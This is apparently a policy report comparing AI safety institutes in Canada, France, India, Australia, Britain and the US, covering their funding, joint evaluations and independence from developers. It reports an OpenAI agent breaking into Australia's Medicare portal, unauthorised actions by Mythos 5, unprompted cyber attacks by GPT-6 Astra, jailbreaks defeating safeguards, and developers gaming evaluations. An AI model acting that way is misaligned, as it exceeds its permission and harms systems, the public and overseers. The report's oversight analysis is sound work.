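Canada's design has one clear advantage over Britain's in recruiting, because a professor can take a grant and keep her laboratory, students and tenure, whereas UK AISI has to persuade her to become a civil servant. CIFAR and the three national institutes warned the government in July 2025 of an "unprecedented global war for AI talent". In May 2026 the government gave CIFAR C$24 million for 20 new research chairs and 22 renewals, according to BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid “global war” for talent*.

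That brought the number of chairs to 143. CIFAR says they belong to the third most influential AI research community in the world, but the ranking uses CIFAR's own data and covers AI research in general. It does not show how many of these people work on safety, or how many would have left without the money. The safety institute's grants probably do more to draw researchers already in Canada into safety work than to stop them leaving.

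A small funder can also contribute to a larger programme. In July 2025 the Canadian institute put C$1 million, through CIFAR, into UK AISI's Alignment Project, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. The project had C$29 million in total and offered grants of up to C$1.8 million, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada partners with United Kingdom* (2025). Canada's contribution was smaller than the largest grants, but it gave the institute a part in a programme far larger than it could have funded alone.

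### Canada's new money in 2026

Mark Carney's government kept the institute after the change of prime minister in 2025, and in its June 2026 AI strategy promised another C$50 million to "expand" the institute's capabilities. Western Standard's *Federal government launches national AI strategy* lists the institute's tasks as monitoring risks, conducting technical research and evaluating AI systems. If the institute evaluates more models itself, it will need testers as well as grant managers.

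The government is also investing C$150 million outside the institute, in Bengio's efforts to build safer AI, according to Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says* (2026). This is three times the institute's original budget.

In December 2026 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, gave the institute C$2 million for cyber defence research on understanding attacks that use AI, securing agents and detecting threats earlier. The funding came days after an apparent attack on federal systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and about 125,000 documents in an export control system, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Ministers can evidently redirect a funding institute quickly after a shock, but the research will still take time.

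### France's four partners

France inaugurated the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, shortly before hosting an international AI summit in Paris. INESIA brings together four existing public bodies under a new name, without creating a new legal entity. They are LNE (2025), the national measurement and testing laboratory; ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency; Inria, the national institute for computer science; and PEReN, a unit of data scientists who help the state examine digital platforms.

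The members have complementary skills. If a ministry wanted to buy a speech recognition system for emergency calls, LNE could measure its errors, ANSSI could look for ways to break into it, and Inria could study why it failed with certain accents. LNE had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotic systems by the time INESIA opened. A new institute would need years to gain as much experience, though most of those systems were presumably much simpler than a frontier model.

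The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, leads INESIA with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise, according to Indiplomacy. ANSSI is part of the secretariat, so the secretariat can give it instructions. Inria and LNE have their own managers and other work to do. If a developer offered a model for two weeks at short notice, the secretariat would have to get several organisations to release people at once, and agree with them on who would hold the model and who would sign the report.

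*Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), an AI policy dossier from the French government's Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, calls INESIA a first in Europe. Britain's institute was more than a year older, so the claim can apply to the EU at most. It is hard to tell what INESIA has added to the work of its members, because one of them, LNE, already had a long record of evaluating AI. Tests that no member could have done alone would be better evidence of the institute's value.

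### India's hub and spokes

The government describes the IndiaAI Safety Institute's structure as a hub-and-spoke model. The hub is the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme that began in March 2024, and the spokes are universities, companies and other partners that take on projects. According to documents from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, the research will use Indian datasets and reflect the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. IndiaAI says the research should also be relevant to the developing world.

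This emphasis makes sense because India has many languages that foreign developers may test only lightly. A safeguard that recognises a request for violence in English may miss the same request in Tamil, and a detector of faked voices may work less well on speech unlike its training data. These gaps can already harm people, regardless of how frontier models develop. Canada's institute has also helped to address them by contributing to international tests in Telugu, which tens of millions of Indians speak.

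The Indian mission chose its projects in two rounds. The first produced eight, on subjects including bias, privacy, auditing algorithms and "machine unlearning", which means removing the influence of some training data from a model. The mission invited proposals for the second round on 10 December 2024 and received more than 400. A committee drawn from several kinds of organisation advised on the proposals, and the mission selected five, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). The decision took about ten months. One of the five, Saakshya, is a tool that uses several AI agents to detect deepfakes, as Tech Observer reports.

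Both rounds began before the government announced the institute. In December 2024, ministers told Parliament about the first projects and, separately, about a consultation on what a safety institute should do (Rajya Sabha, 2024). The projects show that India was funding AI safety research, but they are weak evidence that the institute itself has changed much.

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (more than $1 billion) over five years, but this also covers computing power, Indian foundation models and AI adoption, so it reveals little about the institute. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) still described the institute's tools and frameworks as under development.

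### Australia's small branch

Australia came later and copied more of the British design. On 25 November 2025, ministers announced an institute to "evaluate emerging AI capabilities" and support action on risks (Ayres and Charlton, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*). According to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*, the institute replaced an advisory body announced by the government in 2024 and expected to develop mandatory rules for AI.

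The institute is a branch of the industry department. According to internal papers that the department released in July 2026, its funding is A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26 (ministers usually say A$29.9 million), then A$7.9 million a year. Only A$3.5 million was for the first year, so the next three average about A$8.8 million each. The permanent funding is about 10 per cent below that average, before adjusting for inflation.

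*Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, divides the branch into four teams. One watches for new risks and harms, and another tests advanced systems. A third advises agencies and regulators and works with the intelligence services, and the fourth tracks what regulators do about the risks. The institute does not advise the public. The National AI Centre, another government body, turns the institute's findings into guidance for companies.

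So three of the four teams mainly gather information and try to get other people to act on it. The testers can get technical help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and from CSIRO, its national science agency. The department expected in-house testing of frontier models to start by 30 April 2026. It says on the institute's website that it now has technical specialists, has contributed to several joint tests with other countries, and has memoranda of understanding with frontier developers.

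Its head is Kate Conroy, a philosopher who previously led work on AI for the Royal Australian Air Force. According to the ADM+S Centre, an academic research centre, she plans to cover both frontier risks and harms that Australians already face, especially the most vulnerable. That is a wide remit for a small branch. The independent senator David Pocock compared its budget unfavourably with those of Britain and Canada. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, replied that the institute would "get stronger and better over time". In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, the independent MP Kate Chaney argued for A$100 million a year, more than 12 times the institute's permanent funding.

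### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent made the Medicare server carry out its instructions. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

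OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, when it wrote to an email address for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, noticed the message the next day. The AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email, at the same time as the prime minister's office, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

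The institute, whose job includes monitoring harms from AI, heard about the first known case of this kind in Australia three months late. It could hardly have found the breach itself, because OpenAI had the agent's records and the portal's operators had noticed nothing, but someone in government could have told it within a day of reading the email. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese set up a taskforce to review the response and that the Signals Directorate helped with the forensic investigation.

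Testing the public version of OpenAI's product would probably not have prevented the breach either, because the agent was internal and lacked the safeguards that customers' models have. To catch such a problem, an outside tester would need to know how a developer uses its models before release, and the developer would need to report incidents quickly.

### Testing for a new regulator

On 10 November the government announced a plan to give the institute a much larger role. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents rapidly. The institute would carry out the checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Ministers intend to introduce the law in 2027. If Parliament passes it, the institute will test models but have no power to punish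 anyone, while a separate regulator will be able to penalise companies that refuse testing. This is close to the division of labour that works for accident investigators.

A parliamentary committee's final report went further, recommending that evaluators work inside the developers with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. This access could reveal risky internal use of a model like OpenAI's agent. The committee also wanted more money for the institute and limits on how regulators use information that companies must report, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Regulators could still investigate the same events independently.

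Most frontier developers train their models abroad, so the committee suggested that these developers could meet the requirements through institutes in other countries. They would then not have to repeat the same test for every government. But Australia would depend on how much those institutes could see and were allowed to share, and the US government's September request had put even UK AISI's early access in doubt. Australian researchers had already lost access to leading American models under the June export controls, which the Australian Academy of Science complained about in *To make AI work for Australia’s interests*. The Australian government hopes to gain more influence by persuading developers to train models in Australia.

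The present budget would not support much compulsory testing, so a law could give the institute access to developers before it had enough staff to use it. If a post cost A$250,000 a year including overheads, A$7.9 million would pay for about 31 people and leave nothing for computing. Three of the four teams do work other than testing. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find capable testers and how anyone would know they were capable.

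### How much exists beyond the announcements

| Country | Central body | Who does the technical work | Work so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Office in the innovation department | University researchers through CIFAR; the National Research Council | 10 Catalyst Grants, 2 Solution Networks and 13 government projects by November 2025; joint tests |
| France | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, with the economy ministry | ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN | Long experience among the members, most of it older than INESIA |
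| India | IndiaAI Mission | Universities, companies and other partners | 13 projects from two rounds that began before the institute |
| Australia | Branch of the industry department | Its own specialists, with the Signals Directorate and CSIRO | Contributions to joint tests |

Canada and Australia have offices with identifiable work of their own. In July 2025 the Canadian institute published a research agenda on AI-generated content for the international network, as part of a track it leads with Australia. France's testing capacity belongs to its institute's members. India has a grant programme, and its institute is still mostly a name for part of that programme.

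China's nearest equivalent also works through existing bodies. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, links institutions such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and represents them in discussions abroad. Kenya belongs to the international network, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada counts it among the countries with "equivalent offices". But a government can send an official to meetings without having an institute, so Kenya may be a member without having staff who test models.

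## Joint work between institutes

Institutes save work by cooperating, because one that trusts another's methods does not have to repeat the other's tests. A small institute can also learn from one with a hundred testers. A country that no developer trusts with an unreleased model may still hear from an ally what the model can do. So far the institutes have shared methods fairly freely, but most of their published joint work on unreleased models has been between Britain and the United States.

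### The Network

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments promised that their institutes would cooperate. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the summit's statement set no specific goals or mechanisms for this. The statement only listed things that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information and developing evaluations together.

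The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China had attended the Bletchley Park summit but was not a member, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted. India has since set up an institute but is not on the Network's July 2026 list of members.

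The members adopted a mission statement that describes the Network as a "forum", and the US institute became the first chair. According to NIST's November 2024 fact sheet on the founding meeting, the members chose four priorities: research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting results, and sharing information with a wider range of countries. They signed no treaty, and no member has to share results or use the Network's methods. They also set up no common budget. At the meeting, governments and foundations separately pledged more than $11 million in total for research on AI-generated content, and each kept control of its own money.

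In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference, and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the British government attributed the change to the group's evolving priorities and the need for measurement to keep pace with the technology. It gave no reason for dropping "safety" in particular, the change that MLex emphasised in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Britain and the United States, whose institutes are the network's two largest testers, had already removed "safety" from their institutes' names that year.

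The American government also began to describe its purpose in the Network differently. TIME reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned at the founding meeting against advancing AI as quickly as possible "without thinking of the consequences". NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

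Britain became the Network's coordinator when it was renamed. The Network met in Seoul in July 2026, with the United States still listed as a member.

### Three exercises with several teams

| Exercise | Leaders | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading and 14 languages | Small differences in method changed the scores by 5 points or more |
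| Published February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Safeguards in ten languages | The highest pass rates were about 99 per cent |
| Published July 2025 | United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan | Agents: data leaks, fraud and cyber attacks | The highest pass rates for any language were about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for another |

The teams in the 2024 exercise wanted to see whether they would get the same results from the same test. They used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and well-known public benchmarks that were already too easy for the best models. On a set of school mathematics problems, the American team reported a score of 96.4 per cent, the British 94.8 and the Singaporean 89.9. All three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step.

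The teams then exchanged code and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to limits on answer length and to how their software extracted the final answer from the text. A program that cuts the model off too early, or looks for the number in the wrong place, will mark correct reasoning as wrong. After the corrections, the model's score on the Singaporean test rose to 96.2 per cent, which meant that more than half of its apparent mistakes there had been faults in the test.

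The second benchmark consisted of questions about short texts, some of which had no answer in the text. This time the teams deliberately used different prompts. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results as F1 scores, which fall when an answer leaves out correct words or adds wrong ones:

| Team | Prompt | F1 score |
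|---|---|---|
| United States | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 ± 0.4 |

The American and British scores are more than 9 points apart, although each team's stated margin of error is less than half a point. Those margins cover chance variation within one set-up, but not differences between set-ups. If each team had tested a different model, a reader could easily have mistaken the gap for a difference between the models.

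Only the American team ran the language benchmark. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

The February 2025 language exercise addressed that problem. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes it as a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part alongside the three leaders. The teams tested two open-weight models in languages ranging from French and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. They found that literal translation was often not enough, because a request has to sound like something a local person would type. The people marking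 the answers also needed clearer instructions, since two native speakers could disagree about whether a half-hearted refusal was safe.

The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests in the agent exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The agents handled tasks safely about 40 per cent of the time in English, only slightly more often than in other languages, and they did worse in English on some types of task. The AI Security Institute cautioned that the comparison with the 99 per cent of the earlier exercise was only indicative, because the models, topics and amounts of data differed. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a model which refuses a dangerous request in conversation may act unsafely when it has tools.

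Grading agents' behavior was also difficult. Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) report that people and automated graders sometimes disagreed because they judged the task and its context differently. For example, if an agent sends a client a report that includes staff salaries, whether that is a leak depends on who the client is and what the user wanted. The agent may have misjudged both even if no one attacked it. The two institutes therefore ran their own test for leaks during ordinary use.

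The US institute helped lead the first exercise but did not take part in the other two, so the Network's later methods for languages and agents came mainly from countries with few or no frontier developers.

### What the members agree on

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight areas of consensus on evaluation that the Network published in February 2026. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, and describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat it. They should decide whether to measure a model's best or ordinary performance, and check the results for faults, for example by reading transcripts. Each evaluation should have its own description in the report, with headline findings that a non-specialist can understand. The other two areas are stating uncertainty and considering different languages and cultures.

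Few testers would object to any of this, but the members left five harder questions open. They had not settled whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, which tests to run first when money is short, or how much to publish about dangerous abilities. They also disagreed about how flexible report templates should be, and had no settled method for testing a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

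Three members later offered answers to some of these questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's INESIA advised evaluators to ask first what decision a result could change, then start with a test that needs few resources and test further only if it finds something. Singapore's institute recommended testing the whole system in a realistic setting and judging the steps it takes as well as the outcome. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about material such as weapons-related test questions and jailbreaks. This would let readers judge how a test worked without learning how to misuse the model.

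The Network's first full guide followed in July. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is written for private evaluators and builds on the US institute's AI 800-2. Its most useful advice is that evaluators comparing models should always mark the answers in the same way, but may prompt the models differently to find the best that each can do. By this standard, the American and British teams' reading tests in 2024 were both reasonable, but the Americans had measured what the model could do with help, while the British had measured what it did with basic instructions. The guide also tells evaluators to check a sample of automated marking against human judgement, and to record every prompt change and its effect on the score.

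However, the guide covers only automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out tests of safeguards, agents, a model's tendency to misbehave, and the help a model gives to novices. It also does not explain how to interpret results. Governments most need guidance in these areas. The members plan to cover agents next.

### British and American joint tests

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to develop safety tests together, as Jackson reported. That autumn their institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to break its safeguards. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

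In December 2024 the two institutes published a similar test of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. This time their results differed on whether o1 was better at hacking than the other models tested. The American institute used 40 public challenges, of which o1 solved 45 per cent and the best comparison model 35 per cent. The British institute used 47 challenges, some of them private. At "apprentice" level, o1 solved 36 per cent and the best comparison model 46 per cent.

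OpenAI's o1 did better than earlier models on the American hacking tests but worse on the British ones. The American difference amounted to just four challenges, so neither set of figures alone was a safe basis for judging whether o1 was a better or worse hacker. Running different tests was useful here because it showed how much the answer depended on the choice of tasks.

Both institutes later also worked with OpenAI on finished products. OpenAI says this work led to stronger safeguards against biological misuse and faster fixes for security flaws, but as the company being tested, it has an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success.

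In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the results a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the parameters. Governments therefore had some warning of what the model could do before anyone could download it.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents its findings as joint work, without attributing any to one institute. The simulated company network was UK AISI's The Last Ones, and the method for combining scores resembles the one CAISI had used for DeepSeek. The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. The Decoder reported that neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 managed to use any of these flaws to run its own code.

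| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: flaws that the model used to run its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| ExploitBench: overall score | 32% | 24% | Not stated |
| The Last Ones: average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Its success rate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under 1 to about 45 per cent. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison does not show what an ordinary customer could get from those models.

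The institutes called the assessment preliminary because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the tests they could run. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench, while the other models' ratings are based on several kinds of task.

### How much members can share

Sceptics can point out that the Network's members have very different duties. The EU's AI Office can fine developers, so a company that shows UK AISI an unreleased model in confidence is unlikely to want the AI Office to see the results. Some British and American tests use secret information that other members are not allowed to see. Some members also lack agreements with the developers concerned, or have few people who could use a detailed technical report.

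The record largely supports this. The Llama and language exercises used models that anyone could download, and the guide omits the most sensitive kinds of test. Japan's membership did not give it early access to Mythos. A small country therefore gains methods and some published results from the Network, but hardly any information about unreleased models.

Even the close British and American relationship depends on political permission, which can change. In September 2026 the White House asked developers not to share new models with UK AISI, but it had withdrawn the request by 11 October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models for UK testing*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, partly credited a recent summit with King Charles for the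 change. One commentator cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* argued that a British-led network relying on early access to American models could look to Washington like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

But institutes can learn more without exchanging secrets than the objection implies. By sharing code for a public model, the 2024 teams found a fault in a simple mathematics test that changed the score by 6 percentage points. The same fault in a weapons test could lead a government to think a dangerous model is harmless. A British tester also needs no confidential information to learn from a Kenyan colleague that a translated prompt makes no sense.

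Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes extending these benefits by linking the Network to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which all 193 member states established (*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, 2026). The link would give more countries a say in what the institutes measure, but not access to models.

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. If they do, an institute could look up a result before paying to repeat the test. Of the Network's ten members, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed.

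The signatories also saw value in sharing timely information about serious incidents, but agreed only to explore whether this needs a new mechanism. An incident warning can be useful without revealing how a model works or how anyone tested it. Australia, which learned of the Medicare breach almost three months late, did not sign.

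## Independence from developers

Most institutes need developers' help to test unreleased models and have no legal power to require it. This gives developers some influence over the institutes that test them and creates a risk of capture, in which an institute drifts towards serving the industry. Capture can happen without bribery or even bad faith. A tester may soften the wording of a report to keep access to the next model, or avoid a subject that always causes trouble.

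An institute can work closely with a developer without being captured by it. Capture begins when the company's interests start to determine what the institute tests or what it tells the public. In 2025, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes documentation, non-public tools and details of their safeguards. That help made the tests harder for the companies to pass.

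Some work with developers comes close to compromising an institute's independence. The AI Security Institute says its collaborations allow it to support companies' "safety-related decisions". If the same people help to design a safeguard and later test it, they are partly judging their own work.

### Access that a developer can withdraw

A developer can influence an institute without threatening it, because both sides know that there will be another model in a few months and that the developer can withhold it from the institute.

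Anthropic left UK AISI out of the tests of Mythos 5.1 shortly after the institute published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, as ITPro pointed out. Anthropic gave no reason. The timing would fit retaliation, but US policy explains the decision at least as well, since no organisation outside the United States had the model and the White House asked for similar restrictions later that month. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported British fears that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

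The institute could do nothing about it, whatever the reason. The White House changed its position after Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, lobbied it, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

A legal right to access developers' models would be a stronger safeguard than publicly naming developers that refuse access. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that a parliamentary committee asked the government in 2024 to name developers that had refused to share models before release. In January 2026, ministers were still declining to discuss access to individual developers' models.

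### Staff who come from developers or leave for them

Several of UK AISI's leaders and technical staff used to work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Such people may trust former colleagues too readily, still own shares in the company, or hope to go back, but they may also be unusually critical. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, says many took a pay cut to join and privately worry about the safety of new systems.

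The most detailed public rules are those for Ian Hogarth, the chair, who had invested in several AI companies before his appointment. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), he sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Faculty at their value in June 2023, when he took the job, so he did not profit from any later rise in their price. He also arranged to make no personal gain from his shares in Stability AI.

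Hogarth remained a partner at the investment firm Plural but agreed not to take part in its decisions about companies within the institute's scope, or to pass on confidential information. He also stays out of government purchasing decisions involving companies in which he has a financial interest. The terms are fairly strict, although they let him keep small passive stakes in such companies through collective funds. But the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first published his interests in October 2024, sixteen months after he started, so for most of that time the public could not check them.

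Other civil servants must declare shareholdings that their work could affect, but departments do not normally publish these declarations, so outsiders can't tell whether a tester who once worked for a developer still has shares in it.

Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic tested the rules for people going from government to AI developers. Clifford helped set up the taskforce that became UK AISI and later advised the prime minister on AI. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that he would run its relations with governments outside the United States. He planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Anthropic said he would stay out of any matter concerning the company (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

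Officials learned on 31 July of ARIA chair Matt Clifford's job at Anthropic and agreed in August that recusal was enough, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister (McDonald, 2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" on 4 September, and Clifford resigned two days later. He stayed until 6 November under stricter terms, which barred ARIA from agreeing any partnership with Anthropic before he left. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* notes that nobody accused him of impropriety.

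In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve. McDonald gave no example in his reply, though he ordered a review of the process. An AI institute should probably treat some conflicts as too serious for recusal, because only a few companies train frontier models and much of the work is comparing those models. A senior tester who owned shares in Anthropic could not do the job while recused from discussions of the company, so selling the shares is a better remedy than recusal.

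Politicians have made similar moves. The Greek news site Dnews reports that Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the institute, advises Microsoft and Anthropic, and that the former chancellor George Osborne has joined OpenAI. It quotes Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy, who says that people who take inside knowledge of AI policy to a company give it a huge advantage.

Banning anyone with ties to developers would also do damage, because few people who have never worked at one know how frontier models work. The White House removed Collin Burns as head of the American institute partly because of his links to Anthropic.

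### Money and free use of models

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government put in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million between them. According to the government's description, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI's half is computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic's half is credits, access and technical support.

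A credit lets the lab use a company's model without paying, up to a certain value. It costs the company only the computing, which may be much less than the price it charges customers. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* puts Anthropic's operating expenses last year at more than $12 billion, so even at full price its £100 million would be about 1 per cent of that. The two promises are large for the British side, together worth twice the public money for the lab and more than three years of UK AISI's basic budget.

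The lab will be an independent non-profit, separate from UK AISI. UK AISI's extra £120 million comes from the government, so the credits don't fund the people who test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But if UK AISI found that one of these models gave dangerous help with pathogens, ministers considering a public warning would know that their own biosecurity lab had built its tools on that model and was using it for free. Having two donors and a research partnership with Google DeepMind makes the lab less dependent on any one company.

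The government could reduce the risk by publishing the terms, including when the credits expire, whether a company can withdraw them and whether the lab may publish results that a donor dislikes. It should also pay for the computing that UK AISI uses in its tests.

Industry can support an institute without giving it anything. The trade association techUK had asked the government for more money for UK AISI, and its *Budget Bytes* called the £120 million a "welcome win". Companies have good reasons to want a competent tester, but they may also prefer one that cannot compel them.

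### Who controls the report

A developer that shares secrets with an institute will reasonably want to check the institute's report before publication. But if the developer has the right to remove trade secrets, it could misuse that right to remove embarrassing results. The confidentiality clause in the American bill H.R. 9363 might allow this.

The public sometimes learns of an institute's findings mainly from the developer. According to Transformer, the accounts OpenAI published of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published of Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that the American institute found. The companies deserve credit for including these findings, but a developer that writes the summary also chooses which faults to mention and how serious to make them sound.

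Mint reports that staff are bound by strict non-disclosure agreements, so they can do little to correct an incomplete account. Parliament can question the institute, but this has been slow. In September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

A better arrangement would give the developer a short, fixed period to correct errors and identify secrets. The institute would then decide what to publish, and could print the developer's objections next to its own findings. Its staff would also need a protected way to tell a parliamentary committee if someone had suppressed a result.

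### Ministers who want investment

Even if its testers are independent, an institute reports to ministers who may want something from the companies. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, the February 2025 speech that renamed UK AISI, Kyle promised one of the world's biggest clusters of AI innovation. He also described the institute's work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier companies.

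Computer Weekly covered the renaming together with a new agreement between the government and Anthropic on using AI in public services. In July 2025 the government signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered public services, possible investment in British infrastructure, and closer work with UK AISI. OpenAI could thus discuss its investments and the testing of its models under one agreement. Neither agreement gave either company a say over test results, but a minister who has just announced such a partnership may be reluctant to announce that the partner's model is dangerous.

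That same month, an MP asked whether ministers planned to give UK AISI statutory powers. In its answer, recorded by Parallel Parliament, the government called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems, but it did not mention the institute.

The institute's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 only partly separated it from the department that promotes the technology industry, because Narayan is a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Putting the institute under a minister with no responsibility for attracting AI investment would make the separation clearer.

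### Findings that embarrassed developers

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, argued in *Under the radar?* (2024) that evaluations are useful but can't establish on their own that a model is safe, partly because developers can game them. Hatheway (2026) wrote in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that companies own nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and that academics who depend on them for computing end up asking different questions. She also objected to the White House's plan to design its reviews with the companies under review.

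Defenders of the institutes reply that outsiders without access know less, which is true of some important tests. For example, when UK AISI measured how often GPT-6 Astra attacked targets without being asked, it used a version with the cyber filters off, which only OpenAI could provide. Defenders also say that the institutes do publish findings that embarrass developers, and five British publications support this claim to different degrees.

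| Publication | Main finding | How awkward for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the US institute (November 2024) | Known jailbreaks usually defeated the built-in safeguards | Fairly, though the model was already on sale |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The most capable model at cyber attacks the institute had tested | Hardly, since Anthropic had itself restricted the model over its cyber abilities |
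| The July 2026 incident | Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions | Very, and for the institute too |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Unauthorised attacks on outside software in 29.2 per cent of runs | Very |
| Letter to the prime minister (November 2026) | AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it | Slightly |

The Mythos result is poor evidence of independence. Liz Kendall, then the business secretary, used it to warn companies about their defences, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*, but praise for a model's power can also help to sell it. The letter criticised the direction of the whole industry, and the passages that Prime Minister Andy Burnham read to MPs, quoted in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, did not single out any company.

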